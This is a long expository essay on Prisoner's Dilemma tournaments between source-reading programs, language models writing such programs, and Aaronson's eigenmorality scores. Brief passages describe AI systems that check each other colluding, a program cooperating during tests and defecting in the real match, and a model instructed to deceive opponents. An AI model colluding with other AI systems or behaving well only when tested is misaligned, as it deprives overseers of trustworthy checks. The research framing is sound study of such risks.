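In 2013, Alex Mennen held a tournament on LessWrong for programs that could read each other's source code. Each entrant submitted a function written in the programming language Scheme. Each function played one round against every other entry. It received the opponent's source code as input and had to return C or D within a time limit.

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists 21 entries. Some used fairly intricate strategies, but the top three ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. They scored 39, 38 and 36 points, and the winner, written by Margaret Sy, was more likely to defect than to cooperate.

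None of the three leaders reasoned by proof, then, and a program that did would have struggled with the time limit.

The result depended more on which programs were entered than on the theory. One commenter on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* thought that most people had found the problem too hard and sent in something very simple. The few who tried harder prepared for each other and neglected the simple programs. The same commenter expected random programs to do terribly in a second tournament, because a program can easily detect them and defect. Luck also mattered, since each program played only 20 matches and a single point separated the top two.

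In 2014, the LessWrong user tetronian2 organised a follow-up with eleven entries, this time for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Entrants wrote their programs in Haskell and faced a smaller penalty for exceeding the time limit. The programs could run each other but could not see each other's code, which ruled out both CliqueBot and FairBot. One entrant played a variant of tit for tat without simulating. Both tournaments took place before Oesterheld's 2018 paper on the ε-grounded FairBot.

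### Eight programs with proven outcomes

Duclaux and colleagues avoided the time limit by not running their programs. They proved in Lean what each of eight programs does against each of the others when the proof budget is large, and then calculated which programs players would choose. Some of the programs come from Mennen's tournament. The payoffs are 3 for exploiting the opponent, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited.

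CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot are four of the eight. The other four simulate the opponent against test programs:

- TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result.
- DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against any opponent that cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with the others if they cooperate with at least one of CooperateBot and MirrorBot, a test program that copies its opponent's simulated move.

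The table shows the points each program on the left scores from the proven moves. The last column gives its total from one match against each program, including a copy of itself.

| | Coop. | Defect | TitForTat | D | O | E | Dupoc | Cupod | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
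| DBot | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| EBot | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 7 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 7 |

DupocBot has the highest total, but two of its results depend on the open question about proof length. DBot and EBot both cooperate with DupocBot because it defects against DefectBot. To prove that they cooperate, DupocBot must prove that one of its own searches fails. The table covers the case in which no such proof fits into the budget, so DupocBot defects and earns 3 from each. If the proofs do fit, both sides cooperate and DupocBot's total falls to 13, level with TitForTatBot's.

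### The equilibria

A player may also choose at random among the eight programs. Duclaux and colleagues computed every equilibrium of this larger game exactly. They found 21 "extreme" equilibria, the corner points whose mixtures give all the others. The 21 extreme equilibria fall into three groups.

| Group | Mixtures that either player can use | Extreme equilibria | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each |
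|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DupocBot alone; CooperateBot 2/3, DupocBot 1/3; TitForTatBot 2/3, DupocBot 1/3; CooperateBot 2/3, TitForTatBot 2/9, DupocBot 1/9 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | CooperateBot 1/2, OBot 1/3, EBot 1/6 | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot alone; DefectBot 2/3, OBot 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The two players can use different mixtures from the same group, so the four cooperative mixtures give 4 × 4 = 16 equilibria. DupocBot is the only program that appears in all of them, and each player always chooses it with probability at least 1/9.

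A short calculation shows where 1/9 comes from. Suppose a player chooses CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and DupocBot otherwise. These three programs all cooperate with one another, so an opponent who also uses them earns 2. Two other programs could tempt the opponent away:

- DefectBot earns 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the other two, so the equilibrium requires 3c ≤ 2.
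- OBot earns 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DupocBot, so it requires 2c + 3t ≤ 2.

The largest value of c + t that satisfies both conditions is 8/9, with c = 2/3 and t = 2/9. This leaves 1/9 for DupocBot, the only one of the three that defects against both DefectBot and OBot.

The figure depends on the payoffs and on which programs are available. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same calculation gives a minimum of 1/4. If CIMCIC is added to the library, DupocBot isn't needed, because CIMCIC also cooperates with itself and cannot be exploited. The theory does guarantee that, for large budgets, a pair of DupocBots is an equilibrium whatever other programs are available. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* reports a similar pattern for its nine programs, with many cooperative equilibria that the ordinary game lacks.

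### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so we can't tell from the list alone what players will end up doing. Duclaux and colleagues therefore simulated *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of evolution in games. Members of a large population meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows whenever it earns more than the average.

Each of the 1,000 populations started from a random mixture of the eight programs, and all of them reached full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot survived together in 955 populations. DupocBot made up at least 15% of every final population.

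DupocBots replace DefectBots because they lose nothing by playing against them. In a population of DefectBots, every program earns 0. A few DupocBots also earn 0 against DefectBots, but they earn 2 against each other, so their share grows. The growth is very slow at first because DupocBots rarely meet each other.

Four variations test how much this depends on the entrants and on the open question about proofs.

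| Programs | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| The eight, without CupodBot | 100% |
| The eight | 100% |
| The eight, plus CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot | 97.5% |
| Those ten, plus CIMCIC and DIMDID | 100% |
| The eight, if DupocBot finds the two disputed proofs | 95.9% |

DupocTrollBot defects only against the exact text of DupocBot and cooperates with every other program, including DefectBot. DefectBot therefore scores 3 points against it and DupocBot scores none, and 23 populations were still stuck in full defection at the end of the longest simulations. CIMCIC makes the same moves as DupocBot against the original eight programs, but its text is different, so DupocTrollBot cooperates with it. Adding CIMCIC and DIMDID (which defects if it proves "if I defect, my opponent defects") brought every population back to cooperation.

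In the last variation, 41 populations remained in full defection. The group of fully cooperative equilibria can't be quite the same in this case, although Duclaux and colleagues describe it as unchanged. If DupocBot cooperates with DBot, DBot earns 3 from CooperateBot and 2 from DupocBot, so it beats any mixture of those two alone. TitForTatBot must also be present to prevent this. The minimum of 1/9 for DupocBot still holds, because the mixture that attains it contains enough TitForTatBot.

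These percentages also depend on the mixture of programs each simulation starts with. When the mixtures are uniformly random, DefectBot holds a majority in only about 8 of every 1,000. A real population might well start with far more defectors. Cooperation would then take longer to spread, or might not spread at all if the population contained programs like DupocTrollBot.

### When programs know only part of the opponent's identity

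Real players rarely see each other's complete code, so Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a *belief*, a list of probabilities for which of the eight programs it is facing. The program works out what it would do against each candidate and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the sum reaches a threshold α, which they call its caution. With α = 0.8, for example, a program cooperates if there is at most a 20% chance that its opponent is one it would defect against.

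The beliefs were built in two ways. Both give more probability to programs that resemble the true opponent, but one measures resemblance by behaviour (the number of opponents against which two programs move differently) and the other by the structure of the code. The beliefs also varied in how informative they were, measured by the transparency level t, which is the share of the initial uncertainty that the information removes. At 0 the information reveals nothing about the opponent, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, or the answers to three yes-or-no questions, so a level of 0.5 provides 1.5 bits.

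At each caution level shown here, full cooperation appeared suddenly at a certain transparency.

| Caution α | Lowest t for full cooperation, resemblance by behaviour | Lowest t, resemblance by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above the threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were in three narrow ranges of t, where populations cycled endlessly among four programs and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

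The last line of the table follows from how the beliefs are built. Unless a belief identifies the opponent exactly, it gives every program in the library some probability, including DefectBot. A DupocBot that requires certainty therefore never cooperates, however small that probability is. A DupocBot that requires less than certainty does cooperate, but it can be exploited, because its actual opponent may be one of the programs to which its belief gave a low probability.

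More information did not necessarily produce more cooperation, because it also changes the inputs that programs respond to. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether the set of equilibrium outcomes always grows with transparency. If DupocBot finds the two disputed proofs, there is no longer a single threshold at higher caution levels. As transparency increases, cooperation appears at some low levels, vanishes and then returns.

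Suppose each player can always replace a program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move the player wants. A theorem shows that equilibria without randomising can then have only the outcomes they have in the ordinary game, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Even a lot of information about a program can therefore be useless if none of it constrains the program's behaviour. For instance, a player who tests the opposing program on a known set of inputs learns nothing about how it behaves on other inputs, so the program can cooperate in the tests and defect in the match.

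Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation to represent collusion, so they conclude that designers should control what AI systems that check each other can learn about one another. The theorem supports this in principle, but the thresholds are for eight small programs and give little indication of where the limits would lie for real systems.

### Language models as readers and authors

Language models can read code informally, as a programmer would, and write new code in response. Two groups have run experiments that use this ability, and none of the programs in them searches for a proof.

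Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested how well language models read such code. They took 239 strategies from a public collection for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. They removed the comments, and in harder versions they also disguised the names of the programs or replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

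The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted correctly 88% of the time when program names were disguised and 84% when every name was replaced. Weaker models did much better when told to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40%, worse than tossing a coin, to 80%. Programs that moved at random were harder to predict.

These scores are encouraging, and newer models may do better, but the task leaves out the main difficulty of modal combat. The opponent is fixed and reads nothing, so a model only has to trace ten rounds of ordinary code. Predicting what FairBot does against its own copy requires a different kind of argument.

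In the second experiment, the open-weight model Kimi-K2 wrote the programs. Two copies of the model each submitted a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds of a game, with each receiving the other's current code as input. Each copy then read its opponent's last program and wrote a new one. Each run had ten of these cycles, and there were ten runs for each pairing.

The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coloured coins. A player earns a point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points.

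Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the model one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or maximise it using deception where that helps. The deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't score much better. Players of all three kinds generally did best against the honest players, who lost only a few points to the others.

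The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first of the ten submissions and much less afterwards. The model still adapted to its opponent, but it now read the opponent's code between matches, when it wrote its next program. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found that only 9.9% of later programs were written without reference to the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves and don't need its code.

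The main weakness of the experiment as a test of the theory is that the programs played repeated rounds. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation over repeated rounds without access to source code, so cooperation here isn't evidence that the programs reached a program equilibrium. In a single round, there are no past moves to respond to, so a program could cooperate conditionally only by using its opponent's code.

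Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics to the three instructions. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over the population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations could settle on either the honest or the deceptive players, depending on where they started. They call the results approximate program equilibria. However, the model competed only against players given one of the three instructions, and nobody checked whether another program would have earned more. All the players used the same model, Kimi-K2, so the results may reflect its tendencies as much as the games.

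Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, gave o4-mini a more structured task. The model reads one player's program and writes the best reply it can for the other player. It then revises the program using error messages and scores from trial games, and after several revisions the players switch roles. The model reads the opponent's code, but the finished program doesn't take that code as input, so this is closer to two programmers taking turns than to Tennenholtz's game.

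The method quickly solved three small games in which each player picks one of three actions. In one of them, the Climbing Game, the best pair of actions gives each player 11, but if only one player switches to the second action, both get −30. The players found the best pair immediately. In another game with penalties, they found a best pair after one revision.

Both players always receive the same payoff in these games, so neither has a reason to defect. They only need to agree on an action, which they can do immediately by reading each other's programs. The players did worse in a grid world where they had to collect food together. Their average score fluctuated and fell in the later stages, and some programs crashed. Lin and colleagues kept the pair of programs from the sixteenth revision because it had scored best.

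## Scoring players by an eigenvector

FairBot and its relatives follow a circular rule about how to act, and an outsider who wants to judge the players faces a similar circularity. In *Eigenmorality*, a 2014 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that a moral person is someone who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. Applying this definition seems to require already knowing who is moral. Aaronson gets around this problem with linear algebra instead of logic, using a method borrowed from search engines.

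### From web pages to players

Aaronson had the idea around 1997, as a student at Cornell University. One of his professors, Jon Kleinberg, had led a project called CLEVER, which ranked web pages by the links between them. Kleinberg defined a "hub" as a page that links to many "authorities", and an authority as a page that many hubs link to. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, later used a single score in their PageRank method, which rates a page as important if other important pages link to it.

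Both definitions are circular but lead to definite numbers. Every page starts with the same credit and passes it along its links. Popular pages collect more, so they have more to pass on in the next round, and eventually each page's share stops changing.

Aaronson's rule for players works in much the same way. Everyone starts with equal credit. In each round, a player gains credit by cooperating with others, and gains more if those others have a lot of credit. Unlike a web page, which becomes important through links from other pages, a player earns credit only through its own cooperation. In this respect the players are closer to Kleinberg's hubs.

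After publishing the post, Aaronson learned that Sep Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina had used the same mathematics in 2003. Their method, EigenTrust, finds trustworthy members of a file-sharing network.

### Matrices and repeated multiplication

Suppose three players, A, B and C, each play against the others and against a copy of themselves. A cooperates with everyone, B cooperates with A and with its own copy, and C cooperates with no one. In the table, 1 means the player on the left cooperates and 0 means it defects.

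| | Toward A | Toward B | Toward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Such a table of numbers is a matrix. A player's new score is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the current score of the player in that entry's column. Updating every player's score this way is called multiplying the list of scores by the matrix.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
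| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

From round 2 on, each update doubles every score, so the proportions no longer change. A list of scores that a matrix only rescales is an *eigenvector* of the matrix, and the factor is its *eigenvalue*. Here the eigenvector is (1, 1, 0) and the eigenvalue is 2. Only the proportions matter, so (10, 10, 0) counts as the same answer.

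In symbols, let Mᵢⱼ be the entry for player i's treatment of player j, sᵢ the score of player i, and λ the eigenvalue. The scores must satisfy

λsᵢ = Mᵢ₁s₁ + Mᵢ₂s₂ + … + Mᵢₙsₙ

for every player i. This is the circular definition written as a set of equations, in which each score depends on the others.

A matrix usually has several eigenvectors, and the starting scores are usually a sum of them. Each update multiplies each part by its eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue outgrows the rest. Aaronson uses that part, the *principal eigenvector*, as the list of moral scores.

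A and B tie in the example, although A cooperates with one more player. That player, C, has a score of 0, so cooperating with it adds nothing to A's score.

### Eigenjesus and eigenmoses

Perhaps A should lose credit for cooperating with C. Aaronson gives the example of a woman who knowingly marries an unrepentant armed robber. Some people would praise her for loving him despite what he does, and others would blame her for rewarding it. Aaronson and his student Tyler Singer-Clark defined one score for each view. Let cᵢⱼ be the fraction of turns on which player i cooperated with player j.

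- *Eigenjesus* uses the entries cᵢⱼ, which run from 0 to 1.
- *Eigenmoses* uses the entries 2cᵢⱼ − 1, which run from −1 for constant defection to 1 for constant cooperation.

Each score is the principal eigenvector of its matrix. With eigenjesus, a player never loses credit for cooperating, and gains more if the other player is good. With eigenmoses, a player can have a negative score, and others lose credit for cooperating with it and gain credit for defecting against it.

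For A, B and C, eigenmoses replaces every 0 in the matrix with −1.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | −7 |
| 4 | 9 | 23 | −9 |
| 5 | 23 | 41 | −23 |
| 6 | 41 | 87 | −41 |

The proportions approach (1, 2, −1). One more update confirms that this is an eigenvector. A gets 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, B gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and C gets −1 − 2 + 1 = −2, so every score doubles and the eigenvalue is again 2. B now scores higher than A because B defects against C. C gets some credit for defecting against itself, since its own score is negative.

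A and C have opposite scores because a player who always cooperates adds up everyone's scores, while a player who always defects subtracts them all.

### When there is only one answer

The method is useful only if it gives a single answer. For eigenjesus, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees one if no matrix entry is negative and the players are *connected*, meaning that a chain of cooperation leads from each player to every other. (If A sometimes cooperates with B, and B with C, then a chain leads from A to C.) Under these conditions, only one eigenvector has no negative scores, apart from rescaled versions of it. It belongs to the largest eigenvalue, and all its scores are positive.

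If at least one player also cooperates with itself, repeated updating reaches this eigenvector from any positive starting scores. Otherwise the scores may never settle. Without self-play, the scores of A, B and C in the eigenjesus example go from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 0), then alternate forever between (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0).

The example with self-play is not connected either, because C cooperates with no one. It still has a single answer, but some other unconnected groups don't. Suppose one programmer submits two CliqueBots and another submits two with a different text. Each program cooperates only with its own kind, so if the two members of each pair have equal scores, each update doubles every score. The lists (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 5, 5) are therefore all principal eigenvectors. Starting everyone with equal credit gives equal scores, but a different start can give different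 ones.

Negative entries remove the guarantee. In a population of DefectBots, every entry for eigenmoses is −1. If the DefectBots all start out good, they are defecting against good players, which makes them bad. They are then defecting against bad players, which makes them good again, so their scores change sign in every round.

The problem can arise even when some players aren't defectors. If three copies of C join A and B instead of one, A's score runs 5, −11, 41, −107 and never settles. The list (1, 4, −1, −1, −1) is still an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2, and its scores seem sensible. But another eigenvector dominates the updates because its eigenvalue, −3, is larger in absolute value.

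Sometimes the matrix has no real eigenvector. For example, CooperateBot cooperates with CliqueBot, which cooperates with its own copy but defects against CooperateBot. Starting from (1, 1), the eigenmoses scores for this pair become (2, 0), (2, −2), (0, −4) and (−4, −4). The pattern then repeats with larger numbers and reversed signs.

### Singer-Clark's tournament

Singer-Clark tested the scores in a project at MIT. In *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players* (2014), he says he wanted to offer a method of moral analysis, not to argue for one moral view.

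Singer-Clark used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After each turn, the match ended with a small fixed probability, so the last turn was unpredictable. Each player met every other player once. The field included tit for tat and several variants, players that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random, and established strategies such as Pavlov, Friedman, Eatherly and Champion. He then calculated the moral scores from the record of moves, ignoring the points.

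Aaronson reports these rankings:

| Strategy | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | First | Below the median |
| Tit for two tats | – | First |
| Tit for tat | Around the middle | Sixth |
| Always defect | Last | Last |

More generous versions of tit for tat ranked above the original on eigenjesus. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, probably did well on eigenmoses because it overlooks a single defection by a mostly good player but still punishes persistent defectors.

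The definition of eigenjesus puts a player that always cooperates first, because it collects everyone's full score, and a player that always defects last, because it collects nothing. Constant defection also comes last on eigenmoses, but the definition doesn't guarantee this, because a player that defected against good players and cooperated with bad ones would rank even lower.

Axelrod, a Python library for running such tournaments, includes both scores. Its documentation page *Calculate Morality Metrics* has a smaller example, with four players, that is easier to check. One of them, Grudger, cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. The first four columns of numbers show how often the player on the left cooperates with each opponent.

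| | Cooperator | Defector | Tit for tat | Grudger | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Grudger | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Tit for tat and Grudger cooperate with Defector only on the first of 200 turns. The scores follow the same pattern as those of A, B and C. Eigenjesus gives the three cooperative players the same score, because how they treat Defector, whose score is 0, doesn't affect their own scores. Eigenmoses ranks the two that retaliate above Cooperator, and gives Cooperator and Defector opposite scores.

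Researchers still use both scores to describe behaviour. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses them to measure strategies for the repeated game, along with simpler measures such as how often a player retaliates.

One might object that the players didn't know anyone would judge their morality. Aaronson replies that they didn't know they were supposed to earn points either. They are programs that execute their code, and both the points and the moral scores are people's interpretations of the moves.

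He thinks a more serious limitation is that the players knew only how an opponent had treated them. By the standard of eigenmoses, a player should defect against someone who is nice to it but cruel to everyone else, which requires information about third parties. (Programs that read each other's code can get this information, as PrudentBot does when it checks how its opponent would treat DefectBot.) Even when the information is available, both scores have the uncomfortable implication that a player should cooperate with someone who mistreats it but treats everyone else very well.

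### Ninety-eight against two

Aaronson raised the best-known objection to the method himself. In his example, 98 of 100 players are always kind to each other and always cruel to the other two, whom they recognise by some trivial feature, such as a long nose. The two are kind to each other and cruel to the 98 in return. Most people today would say the 98 are behaving badly, but they rank higher on both scores.

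With entries 0 and 1, each member of the majority adds up 98 scores in every round, and each member of the minority adds up 2.

| Round | Each of the 98 | Each of the 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 98 | 2 |
| 2 | 9,604 | 4 |
| 3 | 941,192 | 8 |

The ratio between the two groups grows by a factor of 49 each round, so the minority's share shrinks towards 0. In the principal eigenvector, the 98 each score 1 and the two score exactly 0.

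With entries −1 and 1, the first update gives each member of the majority 98 − 2 = 96 and each member of the minority −98 + 2 = −96. The second multiplies these scores by 100, giving 9,600 and −9,600. After rescaling, the scores have already settled at 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, with an eigenvalue of 100.

But changing the sign of every score in an eigenvector gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. So the list in which the minority scores 1 and the majority scores −1 also satisfies the equations. In that list, too, everyone cooperates with good players and defects against bad ones. The choice between the two lists depends only on a convention, such as starting everyone with equal credit or requiring the total to be positive. Both conventions favour the larger group. If only the two minority players had credit at the start, the same updates would end with them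 scored as good and the other 98 as bad.

A split of 51 to 49 gives the same result as 98 to 2. On eigenmoses, after one round and rescaling, each of the 51 players scores 1 and each of the 49 scores −1. Eigenjesus separates the groups more slowly. After 100 rounds, each member of the smaller group has about 2% as much credit as each member of the larger one, and this share keeps falling towards 0.

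PageRank differs from Aaronson's rule because a page divides its credit among the pages it links to. Suppose each player divided its credit equally among those who cooperate with it. Each of the 98 would then pass 1/98 of its credit to each of the 98, and each of the two would pass half to each of the two. If everyone started with 1, everyone would still have 1. Aaronson's rule instead gives the full amount to every cooperator, so credit multiplies faster in a larger group. Dividing the credit would remove the bias towards the larger group in this example, but it would also give everyone the top score, including the people who started the cruelty.

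### What the critics made of it

In the comments on Aaronson's post, Peter Erwin argued that the method measures something like "the product of in-group solidarity and group size" rather than morality. This is exactly right for eigenjesus when groups cooperate only among themselves. If a group has n members who cooperate with each other (and themselves) a fraction s of the time, its largest eigenvalue is n × s. The group with the highest product gets all the credit. Sixty players who cooperate with each other half the time have a product of 30, so they lose to 40 players who always do.

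Erwin concluded that well-disciplined armies would be among the most moral institutions, and that Germany and the Soviet Union would have been right to invade Poland in 1939. He also noted that eigenmoses rewards intolerance towards outsiders. In the example of 98 against two, a member of the majority who began cooperating with the minority would lose about 4% of her score.

Aaronson replied that no way of combining people's preferences could cope with a society like Nazi Germany, whose values had become inverted. His reply mainly concerned a separate proposal in the same post, "eigendemocracy", which would use similar calculations to find whom the public trusts as experts. The reply is a reasonable defence of a voting system, since ordinary voting has the same weakness. It doesn't help eigenmorality much, because the objection requires only two groups that dislike each other, even if neither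 has inverted values.

He was more specific when a commenter asked what the other eigenvectors mean. He said they can reveal clusters of players outside the main one, so the first two eigenvectors together would identify the persecuted minority. This works with entries 0 and 1, where the second eigenvector gives 1 to each of the two minority players and 0 to everyone else. It doesn't work with entries −1 and 1, because every eigenvalue after the first is 0. In either case, the calculation finds the groups but doesn't determine which of them is at fault.

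The computer scientist Luca Trevisan pointed out that the scores can't distinguish a crime syndicate that the majority hates for its crimes from an ethnic minority of the same size that the majority hates for being different, and that hates the majority back. Both cases produce the same matrix, because the matrix records how often players defect but not who defected first. Aaronson accepted this as perhaps the most glaring problem. In an update two days after the post, preserved in his *Archive for June, 2014*, he suggested a new definition, under which moral agents start defecting only against those they have good reason to believe are immoral.

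This definition handles both of Trevisan's cases. If the minority only ever retaliates, it is moral whatever anyone thinks of it, so the majority is immoral for defecting against it first. If the minority is a syndicate that attacked first, it is immoral and the majority is moral. But if both groups defect from the first turn, each is moral if and only if the other is immoral, so there are again two consistent answers. A single-round game has no first defection to look for. Aaronson also left open when a player must forgive someone who has reformed, and whether defecting against the immoral is required or only permitted.

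He narrowed his claim in a further update. He thought an eigenvector calculation could identify the moral and immoral players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma roughly as people would, provided that it accounted for who started each round of defection and that the players could learn how others had behaved. He denied ever claiming that the majority defines what is right.

A commenter on *Scott Aaronson on Google, Breaking Circularity and Eigenmorality*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, objected to judging people at all and argued for cooperating with good actions and punishing bad ones. This requires an independent way to rank actions. Another participant replied that the method was meant to avoid needing one, since people would never agree on it. That is an advantage, but the matrix already contains a ranking of actions, because every cooperation counts as good in itself unless the recipient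 is bad.

In *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023) share Trevisan's concern about timing. They add that the method does not account for accidental moves and is hard to extend to games without an obviously kind option. Their most serious complaint is that a player's score depends on who else is playing. The two minority players would get perfect scores if they were the only players.

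Another approach is to average a player's behaviour over all possible opponents of a simple type, whose moves depend only on the other player's previous move. One of the four measures proposed, reciprocity, is the long-run chance that a player copies its opponent's last move. Tit for tat gets the highest possible value, and a "Bully" that cooperates only after the opponent defects gets the lowest. All four measures tend to be lower for players that earn more points, though the relationship is weak for two of them. Because the measures average over a fixed set of opponents, they don't depend on which other players are present, but they also can't reflect how an opponent has treated anyone else, as Aaronson's definition was meant to.

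Rebecca Newberger Goldstein had anticipated a more basic objection in her novel-like book *Plato at the Googleplex*, also from 2014. A Google programmer tells Plato that something like PageRank could settle what justice is by weighting people's moral judgments by how much other reliable people trust them. Plato gets him to admit that choosing between versions of the formula is already a moral choice. Aaronson agrees, but answers that Google's rankings are useful even though its engineers also need a prior idea of importance to design them. The analogy is limited because users can tell whether a search found what they wanted. A player that always cooperates comes first on eigenjesus and below the median on eigenmoses, and people who disagree about the robber's wife will disagree about which ranking is wrong.

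## The two answers to circularity compared on the same programs

Modal combat produces a table of who cooperates with whom, and an eigenvector score can be computed from such a table, so both methods can be applied to the same programs. Readers of Aaronson's post noticed the connection within days. Joshua Zelinsky wondered how the two ideas would interact and suggested the name "moral combat". Another commenter linked to the 2014 paper and thought it went part of the way towards the account of morality in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. A third suggested considering both alongside DW-NOMINATE, a method that places legislators on a scale by their votes. In *Scott Aaronson on Google, Breaking Circularity and Eigenmorality*, a participant wrote that both approaches are attempts to express the idea that moral agents cooperate with moral agents, modal combat by diagonalisation and eigenmorality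 by finding a stable distribution.

None of these comments takes the comparison further, so the calculations here are new. They follow from the definitions of the programs and the scores.

### Three scores for four programs

CooperateBot cooperates with all four programs, DefectBot with none, FairBot with all except DefectBot, and PrudentBot only with FairBot and its own copy. Their payoffs from one match against each program, self-play included, break down as follows:

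| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

For eigenjesus, let c, d, f and p be the scores of CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. Each program adds up the scores of those it cooperates with:

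λc = c + d + f + p
λd = 0
λf = c + f + p
λp = f + p

The largest eigenvalue isn't 0, so d = 0. The equations for c and f then have the same right-hand side, so c = f, and we can set both to 1. This leaves λ = 2 + p and λp = 1 + p, which combine into p² + p − 1 = 0. The positive solution is p ≈ 0.618, with λ ≈ 2.618.

For eigenmoses, every defection subtracts the other program's score:

λc = c + d + f + p
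λd = −c − d − f − p
λf = c − d + f + p
λp = −c − d + f + p

The first two lines give d = −c. Setting c = 1 and d = −1 leaves λ = f + p, λf = 2 + f + p and λp = f + p. The first and third of these equations give p = 1, so λ = f + 1. Substituting both into the second gives f² = 3, so f ≈ 1.732 and λ ≈ 2.732.

| | Total payoff | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | 12 | 0.618 | 1 |
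| FairBot | 10 | 1 | 1.732 |
| DefectBot | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| CooperateBot | 6 | 1 | 1 |

### Why the orders differ

FairBot and PrudentBot make the same moves except against CooperateBot, where PrudentBot defects and earns 2 extra points. PrudentBot scores 1/λ, or 0.382, lower than FairBot on eigenjesus because it gets no credit for cooperating with CooperateBot. On eigenmoses, FairBot gains that credit and PrudentBot loses the same amount, so the gap is 2/λ, or 0.732.

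CooperateBot comes last on payoff because two programs exploit it. Being exploited doesn't affect either of its eigenvector scores, because a player's score depends on how it treats others, not on how they treat it. DefectBot gets 5 of its 8 points from CooperateBot, but those points don't raise either of its eigenvector scores.

CooperateBot and PrudentBot tie on eigenmoses because each has one fault, and the two faults happen to lower their scores equally. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, and PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. The penalties are equal because the scores of CooperateBot and DefectBot are always opposite.

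The tie is fragile. This table shows how eigenmoses changes when extra copies enter, with the scores rescaled so that CooperateBot always gets 1.

| Field | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 1 | 1.732 | 1 | −1 |
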